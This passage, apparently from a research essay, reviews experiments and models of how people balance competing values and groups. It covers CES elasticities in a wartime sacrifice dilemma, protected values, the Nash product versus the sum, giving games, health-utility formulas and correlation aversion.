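|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0 | 46% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Nash product | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | 54% | 67% | 87.5% |
| Sum | unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fitted elasticities were 1.98 when the civilians supported the war, 1.99 in the baseline framing and 1.88 when the soldiers volunteered. On average, the answers were close to the sum-of-square-roots rule. This rule shows a preference for balance because it never sacrifices one group entirely, but it shifts heavily towards soldiers as each civilian sacrificed saves more of them. Under the same rule, 100 points of health and 20 of freedom ranked above 50 of each, so people would choose that lopsided outcome if the same elasticity applied to those scores with equal weights.

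The weight on civilians changed far more than the elasticity. It was 0.49 when the civilians supported the war, 0.61 in the baseline framing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. When equal numbers of each survive, one civilian is worth about 0.98, 1.25 and 2.1 soldiers respectively in the fitted functions. The last figure is 2.1 rather than 4 (0.80/0.20) because the formula raises the weights to the power 1/σ. Many people think it matters whether someone agreed to take a risk, so these changes are not a mistake, but a function with fixed weights that depends only on the numbers of survivors would miss them.

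The zero point also changes between scenarios. The function counts the civilians spared out of those A might sacrifice in that scenario, so "1 million spared" can mean that 2 million out of 3 million die or that 4 million out of 5 million die. The analysis treats these as the same result for civilians. The contextual concavity model treats laptops in much the same way, valuing each one by its gains over the worst level in the set, and at σ = 2 both formulas have an exponent of ½. Measuring from the number of people at risk is a natural way to think about a rescue, but the results don't show that people have a fixed ranking of death tolls, which an aggregation function over outcomes would need.

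### When opposite extremes average out to balance

A more serious problem is that a function fitted to averages may not describe any individual. Suppose no one compromises and everyone uses a weighted sum, with weight w on civilians and 1 − w on soldiers. Each person saves all the soldiers if r > w/(1 − w), or equivalently if w < r/(1 + r), and otherwise spares all the civilians.

If people's weights range evenly from 0 to 1, the proportion who save all the soldiers at an exchange rate of r is r/(1 + r). That is 67 per cent at a rate of 2 and 87.5 per cent at a rate of 7, the same as the shares in the table for σ = 2. The average choice of these uncompromising people therefore matches that of one person with equal weights and a moderate taste for balance. Other mixtures of people give other elasticities. If half the population always spares the civilians and the other half always saves the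 soldiers, the average share of soldiers saved is 50 per cent at every exchange rate, the same share that maximizing the Nash product would give.

Many of Guzmán and colleagues' participants did compromise, unlike the people in either of these populations. But 18 of the 63 averages come from scenarios with no intermediate option, so they reflect only how many participants chose each extreme. The other averages combine compromises with the answers of people who always chose one extreme, who made up between 31 and 46 per cent of participants in each framing. The function explains 99.75 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of soldiers saved, but this close fit doesn't show that individuals compromised, because the imaginary population with evenly spread weights would fit perfectly.

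The fitted value of 2 therefore describes the group's average answer. Individual people who compromised may have wanted more or less balance than that. The data are public, so it should be possible to estimate an elasticity for each person and see how widely the estimates vary.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. On this theory, an automatic emotional response produces judgements such as "do not kill innocent people", while slower reasoning favours saving the most lives. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested in 2012 that moral dilemmas feel intractable because people cannot weigh the judgements from the two processes against each other. If so, people should choose an extreme and compromise only by accident.

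Guzmán and colleagues propose instead that people have a "moral trade-off system" that unconsciously builds a temporary ranking of outcomes for each situation and picks the best available one. They argue that conscious reasoning could not keep the answers consistent, since a person would have to track up to 435 relations between outcomes.

Greene (2023) answered in a letter that the dual-process theory does not rule out compromise. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he also argued that the theory allows people to respond to incentives, and cited earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional responses with assessments of consequences.

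In their reply, Cosmides and colleagues point out that Greene had previously distinguished "alarm" emotions, which simply forbid an action, from "currency" emotions, which people can weigh against other things. He had treated the response to killing innocents as an alarm, but compromise requires a currency emotion. They also argue that even if a revised theory permits compromise, it includes no process that would make a series of compromises consistent, and it is too vague to predict how many civilians people would sacrifice.

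The reply is persuasive about the 2012 proposal, which seems to rule out frequent and deliberate compromise. The reply's argument from consistency is weaker, because even a procedure as simple as the middle-line rule can pass the GARP test. The dispute has limited bearing on the question of balance, because both sides accept that people compromise. They disagree about the mental process behind it.

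Inferring that process from the answers is also risky. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) criticizes research on the dual-process theory for labelling each choice "utilitarian" or "deontological" and then treating the label as evidence of how the person reasoned. An even split between two answers could come from two kinds of reasoning, one unreliable kind or guessing. Likewise, a compromise could come from weighing lives, splitting the difference or being uncertain about which principle is right.

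### Values that people refuse to trade

Research on protected values suggests that some people don't want to balance certain values at all. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define these as values that resist trade-offs with others, especially economic ones. They propose that protected values come from rules about actions, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. For example, someone may refuse to cut down an ancient forest even if refusing means that more forest disappears elsewhere. An aggregation function that scores only outcomes cannot represent this attitude.

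According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, a refusal to trade, taken literally, means that a person will reject any offer, however large, as if the protected value had infinite utility. In the war dilemma, such a person would first spare as many civilians as possible and consider soldiers only to break ties. No CES function with a finite weight on civilians and a positive weight on soldiers produces this behavior at every exchange rate. Even under the minimum rule, a person would give up some of one value to raise another that is lower.

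In the war dilemma, the share of participants who always spared all the civilians ranged from 9 per cent when the civilians supported the war to 36 per cent when the soldiers had volunteered. At least some of these people were therefore probably following a rule that depended on the circumstances. Participants could save at most seven soldiers for each civilian they sacrificed, so someone who would have required ten gave the same answers as someone who would never sacrifice a civilian.

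How people judge a trade-off also depends on the kinds of values involved. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, between a sacred value and a secular one such as money, from tragic trade-offs, between two sacred values. In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. People disapproved of an administrator who thought about this for a long time, even one who then saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they thought better of an administrator who took longer.

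The war dilemma is a tragic trade-off, since both sides are lives. People may accept compromise there and still reject any exchange of lives for money, so the two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, but together they limit how far the estimate of σ can apply. Lives can also be counted in one natural unit, while health, freedom and honesty have no common one. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that people seldom know the rate of exchange in real moral conflicts. Every scenario in the war dilemma included it.

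Later research has questioned how absolute these refusals are. *How serious are expressions of protected values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) examines claims such as the claim that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting old-growth forest, and looks for challenges that would make people willing to trade. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators sometimes claim a protected value as a ploy, but they don't think this explains what people say in surveys. They accept that people break their own protected values in practice, but argue that these values still matter for public policy.

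Other studies tested whether people with protected values ignore quantities, as an absolute rule would suggest. If destroying any forest is wrong, destroying two might seem no worse than destroying one. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found only a weak tendency for people with protected values to care less about the number of harmful acts. In one of their experiments, some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain, so their refusal depended partly on what the sacrifice would accomplish. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured preferences with two methods. People with protected values were less sensitive to quantity under one method, as in earlier research, but more sensitive under the other. If protecting a value makes people care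 more about how much of it survives, their refusal to trade may reflect a very high weight on that value instead of a strict prohibition.

The way researchers present the options can also determine whether people apply a rule or compare totals. Bartels (2008) asked people to rate decisions that cause harm. Their approval depended on which moral rules they endorsed when they judged a decision on its own, but on the total harm when they judged both choices side by side. In the side-by-side format, whether the harm was done or allowed had no effect. The war dilemma always listed the options and their death tolls side by side, which probably encouraged people to make trade-offs. Asking them to judge each bombing plan separately might have produced more refusals.

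But protected values can also accompany more stable choices. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental scenarios that described the same outcomes as either gains or losses. The description strongly influenced people with few protected values but did not influence those with strong protected values, who were the least willing to trade one value for another. People with strong protected values also tended to favour taking action, which suggests that their values included duties to protect the environment as well as prohibitions on harming it.

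## Experiments on dividing benefits between people

In the war dilemma, people divided deaths between soldiers and civilians. In other experiments, participants divided money, medical care or years of life. One of these compared the Nash product directly with the sum.

### The best compromise between three groups

Moore and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion of three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size, but by different amounts. Depending on the scenario, the benefit was a cheaper medical visit, a shorter wait, a shorter journey or a longer life. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

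The researchers chose many of the scenarios because the proposal with the largest sum of savings is not the one with the largest product. In one example, the first proposal saves one group $1 per visit and each of the other two $101, while the second saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The third proposal has a smaller sum and a smaller product than either of these.

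When participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers in these scenarios chose the option with the largest product, 63 chose neither that option nor the one with the largest sum, and 37 chose the largest sum, making it the least popular choice. Other participants also saw a bar chart, a chart with three-dimensional boxes, or both. The largest sum covers the most area on the bar chart, and the largest product fills the biggest box. In each of these groups, 145 to 165 of 216 answers chose the largest product and 24 to 38 chose the largest sum. The product's lead over the sum grew even with the bar chart, which should have favoured the sum.

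### Which rules fit the answers

These results are strong evidence against the plain sum but weaker evidence for the product in particular. In the main ("focused") scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers, and leaving ties aside, the sum and the product can rank two proposals differently only if one gives 51 to everyone and the other gives 1 to one group and 101 to the other two. The equal proposal then has both the larger product and the higher minimum. Any CES function with equal weights and a σ below about 2.1, such as the sum of square roots, also ranks it higher. Someone with the average elasticity from the war dilemma, which was close to 2, would choose it too.

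Another result suggests that equality itself attracted people. Without charts, participants chose the proposal with the highest product of benefits 54 per cent of the time when a different proposal had the highest sum, but only 42 per cent of the time (56 of 132 answers) when the same proposal had both. Someone who multiplies the benefits should do at least as well in the second case. Perhaps people easily recognise "51 for everyone" as a compromise, and struggle when no proposal benefits everyone equally. The difference is only just larger than chance would explain, and it mostly disappeared with charts.

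Moore and colleagues saw the same trend in a second set of scenarios, with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101. Exactly equal proposals are rare in this set, so the result is better evidence that people want something more than equality.

The random set also matters for the comparison with the minimum rule, where the researchers again report a strong preference for the product. In the focused scenarios, the two rules can never rank a pair in opposite orders, because a proposal with a minimum of 51 has a product of at least 132,651 and a proposal with a minimum of 1 has a product of at most 10,201. With random benefits, the rules can conflict. For example, if one proposal gives everyone 40 and another gives 35, 90 and 90, the minimum rule ranks the first higher, while the product rule ranks the second higher, by 283,500 to 64,000.

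Finally, Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. They tried penalty weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using the focused scenarios and the bar chart. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever the two rules differed. But with a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 the rules always agreed, so the answers fit a sum with a modest penalty just as well as they fit the product.

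### The question, the sample and the starting point

Asking for the "best compromise" may have encouraged balanced answers. Someone could think that 51 for everyone is the best compromise and still think that the other proposal would do more good. The instructions for a language-model version of the task said that groups might have to accept slightly worse outcomes to "best balance the desires of the group". If the human participants read the same explanation, the instructions came close to telling them to look for balance. Asking which proposal the health department should adopt would be a fairer test of whether people choose the larger total benefit.

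The participants were also unusual. All of them lived in the United States and worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They first had to pass a chart-reading test, and only 646 of 3,239 people did. Those who passed are less likely to have misunderstood the charts, but their answers are weak evidence of how everyone else would answer.

The two rules disagreed in only 0.8 per cent of the 19,657 possible focused scenarios and about 17 per cent of the random ones. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers generated the proposals, because a random set often contains one proposal that is better in most respects. Disagreements should be more common among options that survive a first screening, where each gain involves some loss.

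The support for the product also depends on measuring benefits from the status quo. Suppose that everyone would otherwise live to 70, and that one proposal adds 1, 101 and 101 years to the three groups' lives while another adds 51 to each. These numbers are unrealistic, but the scenarios used this range. The lifespans are then 71, 171 and 171 under the first proposal and 121 for everyone under the second. The product of the lifespans is higher under the first (about 2.08 million, against 1.77 million), but the product of the gains is higher under the second. Choosing the equal gain is therefore consistent with maximising the product of gains but not the product of lifespans, though people may not have been multiplying at all.

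### Totals and guaranteed minimums

Some earlier experiments seem to support the sum. Moore and colleagues describe a study by Bruner in which people preferred distributions with a larger total to distributions that gave more to the worst-off person. This is evidence against the minimum rule, but it need not conflict with the results for the product. In the choice between 40 for everyone and 35, 90 and 90, the second option has both the larger sum and the larger product, although its minimum is lower. An experiment that compares only the sum and the minimum, the two ends of the CES family, cannot show that people follow either rule rather than one in between, such as the product.

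Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, offered more options. They had groups of students in North America and Poland agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own incomes. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a guaranteed floor or a limit on how far apart incomes could be. Seventy-eight per cent of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed floor. Under the standard conditions, all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish groups chose it. Of the 356 students whose rankings the book tabulates by group choice, only 5 were in a group that chose to maximise the lowest income.

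A floor gives some protection to the worst-off, but above it, a dollar for the rich counts as much as a dollar for the poor, whereas the Nash product gives more weight to a dollar for the poor. Suppose the poorer and richer halves of a society can have incomes of $10,000 and $80,000 respectively, $12,000 and $60,000, or $30,000 each. With a floor of $12,000, the groups' favourite principle picks the second option, because the first leaves the poorer half below the floor and the third has a lower average. The Nash product ranks the second option last.

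The groups also disagreed about where to set the floor. Across 61 groups, it ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, and more than half chose a floor between $10,000 and $14,000. In their discussions, students worried about letting people fall below subsistence, but also about discouraging work and about supporting people who chose not to work. The last two worries make sense for incomes but have no obvious counterpart in a choice between health and honesty.

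The students also had a personal stake in the choice. Each might have ended up poor, so a floor served partly as insurance. Someone who cared only about their own income could have voted for it out of caution, just as someone might prefer a certain outcome to a gamble without a view on how to balance different values.

### Giving games and the spread between people

Researchers can estimate curvature more directly with giving games. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. A token could be worth more points to one person than to the other, and the values changed between decisions. The researchers paid 10 cents per point for one randomly chosen decision.

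In one decision, each student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two if passed on to the other person. The table shows how a student would divide the tokens under several rules. Rules that count both people give them equal weight.

| Rule | Tokens passed | Own points | Other person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Minimum rule | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Nash product | 30 | 30 | 60 |
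| Sum of square roots | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Sum | 60 | 0 | 120 |

Students passed 19.4 tokens on average, almost exactly what the minimum rule requires. But when Andreoni and Miller matched each student to the closest of three simple rules, only 30.4 per cent were closest to the minimum rule, while 47.2 per cent were closest to caring only about their own payoff and 22.4 per cent to the sum rule. If everyone had followed their closest rule exactly, the average would have been 19.5 tokens. As in the war dilemma, an average that suggests a clear preference for balance can come from a mixture of people with quite different preferences.

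About 43 per cent of the students fitted one of the three rules exactly. Andreoni and Miller grouped the rest by the rule they were closest to and fitted a CES function to each group's choices. The elasticity was 2.64 for the mostly selfish students, 0.74 for those closest to the minimum rule and 3.02 for those closest to the sum. In the first and last groups, a moderate change in the value of a token was enough to shift most of the money from one person to the other.

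Pooling still hides differences within each group. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) estimated curvature for individuals. In the experiment, 76 Berkeley students each made 50 decisions by clicking on a graph. The researchers fitted a separate CES function to the choices of each of 45 students, leaving out those who kept nearly everything and those whose choices were too inconsistent.

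| Fitted elasticity (σ) | Position in the CES family | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | The sum | 2 |
| About 1.1 to 10 | Between the sum and the product | 22 |
| About 1 | The Nash product | 5 |
| Below 1 | Between the product and the minimum rule | 14 |
| Near 0 | The minimum rule | 2 |

Slightly more than half of these students leaned towards raising the total, and about a third leaned towards reducing differences. Only five were close to the Nash product. An average elasticity, even a precise one, would therefore misrepresent most of them. The table also leaves out twenty perfectly selfish students, whose choices show nothing about how they would balance other people's interests.

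Giving games are also limited as evidence about aggregation because the person dividing the money is one of the recipients. The CES function's weights can allow for some selfishness, but people might accept a much steeper trade-off between themselves and a stranger than between two strangers. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) addressed this in the published version of the paper by adding decisions that affected three people, which separate how much people give from how they make trade-offs between others.

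Self-interest can also look like a dislike of inequality. In one part of their experiment, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens 34 students and their partners would get, and let each student lower the value of every token, which reduced both people's earnings. Eight students did so at least once. Most of these reductions came when the partner was due to receive more than the student. If the students had simply disliked inequality, they should have reduced the value just as often when they were ahead.

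### Spreading help

People who give money away without keeping any often spread it widely. In one experiment in Sharps and Schroeder's *The Preference for Distributed Helping* (2019), 99 people imagined having $100 to give to ten people who each needed $100. Forty-eight per cent gave $10 to each, while 22 per cent gave everything to one person. No more than 10 per cent chose any one of the eight options in between. In another experiment, 186 people divided $100 between five farmers who each wanted $100 for seeds. Nearly three-quarters split the money equally, and 13 per cent gave it all to one farmer.

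All the options had the same total, as in Chernev's experiments with equal ratings, so these choices cannot show how much help people would give up for an even split. In the first experiment, most people seem to have followed one of two simple rules, to treat everyone alike or to help one person properly, which doesn't look like a smooth preference for balance.

Sharps and Schroeder attribute the even splits to procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how people allocate the money rather than in who ends up with what. On a seven-point fairness scale, people on average rated giving everything to one farmer 3.06 and giving equally to all five 6.30. Those who saw a larger gap were more likely to spread the money. Because people rated fairness before choosing, the ratings may have influenced their choices. But the preference for spreading also weakened when one person seemed needier than the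 others. This fits the explanation, because favouring a needier person is easier to defend as fair.

Reputation may add to the effect. *Distributing Help Enhances Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people judge donors as more moral when they spread their donations.

### From people to values

Moore and colleagues point out that the same formal rules can combine one person's competing preferences, such as wanting a burger and worrying about animal welfare, but that the assumptions behind those rules may not hold in that case. Applying their results to such a choice requires knowing why people favoured the product rule.

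Levine, Chater and colleagues argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* that much of moral thinking approximates what people would agree to if they could bargain. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person yields the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing and has no reason to agree. If the first person gets x tokens, the product of their gains is x × 2(10 − x), which is highest when x is 5, giving the first person $5 and the second $10. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who divided resources together reached roughly this kind of arrangement and considered it fair.

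Unlike people, values such as health and honesty can't refuse a bargain and don't have lives that could go badly. When one group saves $1 so that two others can save $101, the first group bears the loss and the others benefit, whereas a person who gives up some freedom for better health bears the loss and also gets the benefit. The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism partly because it ignores the distinction between persons, and this objection doesn't apply to tradeoffs within a single life.

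Suppose the three savings in the health scenario all went to one patient, over three visits. The patient could save either $1, $101 and $101, or $51 each time. Almost anyone would take the first offer and save $203 instead of $153. The numbers are the same as before, so most of the appeal of the equal proposal must have come from fairness between the groups. Diminishing returns to money could hardly explain it with sums this small.

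Concern for fairness between people can lead someone to choose an outcome that is lopsided across values. Suppose three people each care equally about health, freedom and honesty, and judge an outcome by its average score on the three. An outcome with scores of 1, 101 and 101 is worth about 67.7 to each person, and one with scores of 51, 51 and 51 is worth 51. The first is better for everyone, so someone who multiplies the three people's welfare would choose it, even though multiplying the three value scores would favour the second.

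There is also reason to expect some carry-over. The patient's savings are all money, so a loss on one visit is easy to make up on another, but health cannot replace honesty so easily. A person with almost no freedom may get less and less from further improvements in health, and would then want some balance between values even if nobody else were involved. But this depends on how well each value can replace the others, which experiments on fairness do not measure.

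Different people may also care about different values. If one person cares only about health, another only about freedom and a third only about honesty, then neglecting any of these values means neglecting the person who cares about it. The case for protecting each person is then also a case for protecting each value. Most real groups fall somewhere between this example and a group in which everyone cares about every value equally, so the argument is stronger when people's priorities differ more.

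A third reason is uncertainty about which moral view is right. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord to treat competing moral theories like delegates who bargain in a parliament. With a sum, a theory that assigns enormous stakes to a decision can outweigh all the others, a problem known as fanaticism. A product limits this. The argument requires only a wish to avoid relying entirely on one theory, so it applies even though theories have no feelings or rights. Moore and colleagues also cite Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who reject the Nash product as too conservative and favour the sum.

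Overall, the objection to applying these results to tradeoffs between values seems stronger, because fairness explains the patterns in these experiments better than diminishing returns or moral uncertainty do. A direct test would keep the numbers from the health scenarios but use them to describe three values in one person's life, and ask which outcome is best.

Moore and colleagues come closest to studying balance across values in their analysis of Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values, rights and duties for and against an action. They treated each value as a group and its relevance to the decision as the group's size. The sum and the product gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 per cent. They did not ask people which verdicts they preferred.

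## Measured willingness to substitute one good for another

Some researchers directly measure how much of one good people will give up for another. They usually ask people to compare two options at a time or to say what they would pay, so there is no middle option to attract choices. They can then use the answers to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is infinite for a plain sum, 1 for the Nash product and 0 for the minimum rule.

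### Hats, pastries and snacks

*Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) dates the first experiment of this kind to 1930. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked one woman to compare a bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, with more than 200 other combinations. He then drew an indifference curve separating the combinations she preferred to the bundle from those she liked less. A sum of logarithms fitted the curves best, so she ranked bundles roughly as a weighted Nash product would. But the hats and shoes were imaginary, and Thurstone disregarded some answers that did not fit a smooth curve.

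Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda used real goods in an experiment published in 1969. Seven students drew indifference curves for money and pens and for money and French pastries, knowing that they would receive one of the bundles and have to eat any pastries on the spot. Most of the curves were convex, which is consistent with a preference for mixtures. For each pair of goods, though, two students drew curves that were concave in places. MacCrimmon and Toda attributed these exceptions to carelessness. Moscati thinks such exceptions are not so rare, and that there would probably have been more if the students had not been allowed to adjust their curves.

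A larger experiment gives an estimate of σ. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, gave 60 people eight units of their favourite drink and eight of their favourite snack. In 32 trials, participants chose between gaining four more of each and another combination, such as one drink and seven snacks. In other trials they chose which combination to lose. Participants received the outcome they chose in one randomly selected trial.

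The choices about gains fit a CES function with a σ of about 3.8 (margin of error roughly 2.6 to 6.9). With equal weights, this function makes four drinks and four snacks as good as one drink and 7.8 snacks. With one drink, the equivalent would be 7 snacks under a plain sum and 16 under the Nash product, so participants on average preferred mixtures only mildly. Of the 60 participants, 38 had curves that favoured mixtures, 11 had curves that favoured extremes, and the researchers could not classify the other 11.

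Participants also tended to prefer mixed losses, with 35 favouring them and 17 favouring concentrated losses. Prospect theory, in which two moderate losses can hurt more than one large one, predicts the opposite. The result also differs from that of Levav and colleagues, who found that people no longer favoured compromise when both attributes were bad. The starting stock may explain the difference. Someone who starts with eight drinks and eight snacks and loses four of each still has four of each, so a person who thinks about what remains would choose the same way for gains and losses.

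A weakness of the design is that the bundle in every gain trial contained equal numbers of drinks and snacks, as did the three bundles in the loss trials. If some participants chose the familiar bundle, or liked the matching numbers as Chernev's students did, their choices would also look like a taste for mixtures. Repeating the experiment with a fixed bundle of, say, six drinks and two snacks would help separate these explanations.

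Still, comparing pairs of bundles has an advantage over asking people to spend a budget at fixed prices, as Andreoni and Miller, and Fisman and colleagues, did in their giving games. Choices from such budgets can show that someone likes mixtures but cannot show that someone dislikes them, because some convex preference will fit any consistent set of these choices (Quah and Tang 2026, *Revealed Convex Preference*).

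For example, a person who maximises the sum of the squares of two quantities dislikes mixtures and spends the whole budget on the cheaper good. A person who maximises the plain sum does the same, although their preferences are convex. The two would choose differently between four of each good and seven of one with none of the other. The first would take the seven, since the sum of squares is 49 rather than 32, and the second would take the mixture, since the plain sum is 8 rather than 7.

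### Adding up health problems

Health economists have to combine dimensions that have no common unit, such as pain and eyesight. They use a multi-attribute utility function, which turns a description of someone's health into a single score.

To build one, researchers first ask people to rate different levels of each problem on a scale from 0 to 100. They then use the standard gamble, in which a person might choose between being blind for certain, with no other health problems, and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The researchers change p until the person finds the two equally good. If this happens at 0.6, blindness has a utility of 0.6 for that person, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

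Nobody could answer this question for every possible state of health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a widely used measure, covers vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 combinations. Researchers therefore ask about a small number of states and use a formula to estimate the rest.

In *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions*, Torrance, Furlong and colleagues explain that the right formula depends on how independent the dimensions are. An additive formula is suitable if each problem lowers utility by the same amount whatever else is wrong. A multiplicative formula lets other problems shrink or enlarge that loss, but in the same way for every pair of dimensions. A multilinear formula lets the pattern differ between pairs, but requires estimating many more constants.

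The Mark 3 formula is multiplicative:

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is a multiplier for one dimension. It equals 1 if the person has no problem there and is smaller for worse problems. Total blindness and total deafness both have a multiplier of 0.61.

| State | Product of multipliers | Utility | Cost of the latest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| Blind | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
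| Blind and deaf | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

A second health problem therefore lowers the score less than it would alone. Some pattern like this is unavoidable when people give single problems such low scores. If each of the eight problems, at its worst level, lowered the score as much in combination as it does alone, the total loss would be 4.8. Under the formula, the worst possible state is only 1.36 below full health, and that state is already rated worse than death.

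But the formula applies the same pattern to every pair of problems, including pairs where it seems implausible. A blind person depends heavily on hearing, so going deaf might harm them more than it would harm a sighted person. Feeny, Furlong and colleagues fitted the formula in *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3* (2002). They compared its scores with directly measured ones for 73 health states and found a correlation of 0.88. The overall fit is good, but the formula could still be wrong about particular pairs. The scores also represent the average preferences of a random sample of people in Hamilton, Ontario, and individuals may combine health problems differently.

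For states that are certain, the formula implies that people would rather have their problems spread out than all in one place, even if they mind a second problem less. Two moderate problems with multipliers of 0.8 each give a utility of 0.51, while one severe problem with a multiplier of 0.6 gives 0.45. The multipliers have the same total in both cases (0.8 + 0.8 and 0.6 + 1), but the formula ranks states by their product, so it favours the more even state.

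For gambles, the same formula ranks concentrating harms in one outcome above spreading them across outcomes. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a person goes blind or deaf, and another decides whether they suffer both or neither. The first toss gives a utility of 0.47 either way, while the second gives an average of 0.57.

### Gambles that pair good with bad

Economists call a preference for the first kind of coin toss "correlation aversion". The two gambles below illustrate it with scores for health and freedom.

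- Spread: an even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80).
- Pooled: an even chance of (80, 80) or (20, 20).

In both gambles, health and freedom are each equally likely to be 80 or 20. The gambles differ only in whether the good scores come together. A correlation-averse person prefers the spread gamble, which always gives them one good score. A correlation-seeking person prefers the pooled gamble, and a neutral person has no preference.

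A person can have correlation aversion without a preference for balance, or the reverse. The table compares four people who each maximise the average of a different score.

| Score for (x, y) | Sure choice between (50, 50) and (80, 20) | Spread gamble | Pooled gamble | Attitude to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | (50, 50) | 1,600 | 3,400 | Seeking |
| log x + log y | (50, 50) | 7.38 | 7.38 | Neutral |
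| −10,000/(xy) | (50, 50) | −6.25 | −13.28 | Averse |
| √(x + y) | Indifferent | 10 | 9.49 | Averse |

The first three people rank all sure outcomes as the Nash product does, and all three prefer balance. But the person who uses the plain product prefers the pooled gamble, because the product of two high scores is large enough to outweigh the chance of two low ones. The fourth person cares only about the total and has no preference for balance, but is correlation averse because they dislike risk to that total. The difference between preferring balance and being correlation averse matters for any rule that judges gambles by their average score, as AI training does when it maximises expected reward.

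A person is correlation averse if having more of one good lowers the value of an extra unit of the other. The product xy does not meet this condition, because an extra unit of x adds y to the score and so is worth more when y is high.

Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, tested people's attitudes to risk without assuming any formula. They asked 98 students in Rotterdam to imagine having €240,000 and 40 more years to live. In one question, the spread gamble gave an even chance of €20,000 more or nine extra years, and the pooled gamble gave an even chance of both or neither. Seventy-four per cent chose the spread gamble, the correlation-averse option. Across all questions about gains, more than 76 per cent of choices were correlation averse.

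When the gambles involved losses, 68 per cent of choices were correlation seeking. For example, 70 per cent of students preferred an even chance of losing both €30,000 and a year of life or losing nothing to a gamble in which they would certainly lose one or the other. Gains and losses started from the same point, so the final outcomes differed. A fixed utility function could therefore explain the reversal, but only if its shape happened to change at about €240,000 and 40 years, figures the researchers had chosen. More likely, the students wanted to be sure of gaining something when facing gains and to keep a chance of losing nothing when facing losses.

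Even the result for gains is weak evidence of a wish for balance. Students who were averse to risk in money alone or in years of life alone were also more likely to be correlation averse. Like the fourth person in the table, they may have disliked uncertainty about the total. All the stakes were hypothetical, and students gave the same answer to repeated questions only 77 per cent of the time.

Whether people are correlation averse also depends on the goods. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found that people were on average correlation averse about outcomes at different times, meaning they preferred gambles in which a good result at one time made up for a bad result at another. By contrast, Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2022), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the quality-adjusted life year model*, found that people wanted quality of life and length of life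 to go together.

This makes sense, because extra years are worth more to a person who can enjoy them. It also fits the usual calculation of quality-adjusted life years, which multiplies years by quality. Suppose a person may live 10 or 20 years, at a quality of 0.5 or 1. If the longer life is also the better one, the outcomes are worth 20 and 5, an average of 12.5. If the longer life is the worse one, both are worth 10. People who prefer the first gamble may still want a balance between quality and length when the outcomes are certain.

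Concern for fairness can also affect whether people are correlation averse or correlation seeking. In *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015) paired a person's own wealth with waiting time in one experiment and with someone else's wealth in another. In the second pairing, a spread gamble always leaves one person richer than the other, while a pooled gamble makes them rich or poor together. Someone who dislikes inequality therefore has a reason to prefer the pooled gamble, which is the correlation-seeking choice, although a simple analogy between balance and correlation aversion would suggest the opposite.

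Chung and colleagues tested whether people who liked mixtures under certainty were also more cautious about risk. The same participants chose between gambles on drinks and snacks, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how quickly the value of each further unit fell. This estimate barely correlated with the curvature in their riskless choices (0.18 for gains). The comparison covered only 41 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. Even a correlation of 0.47 would make attitudes to risk a poor guide to how much balance someone wants.

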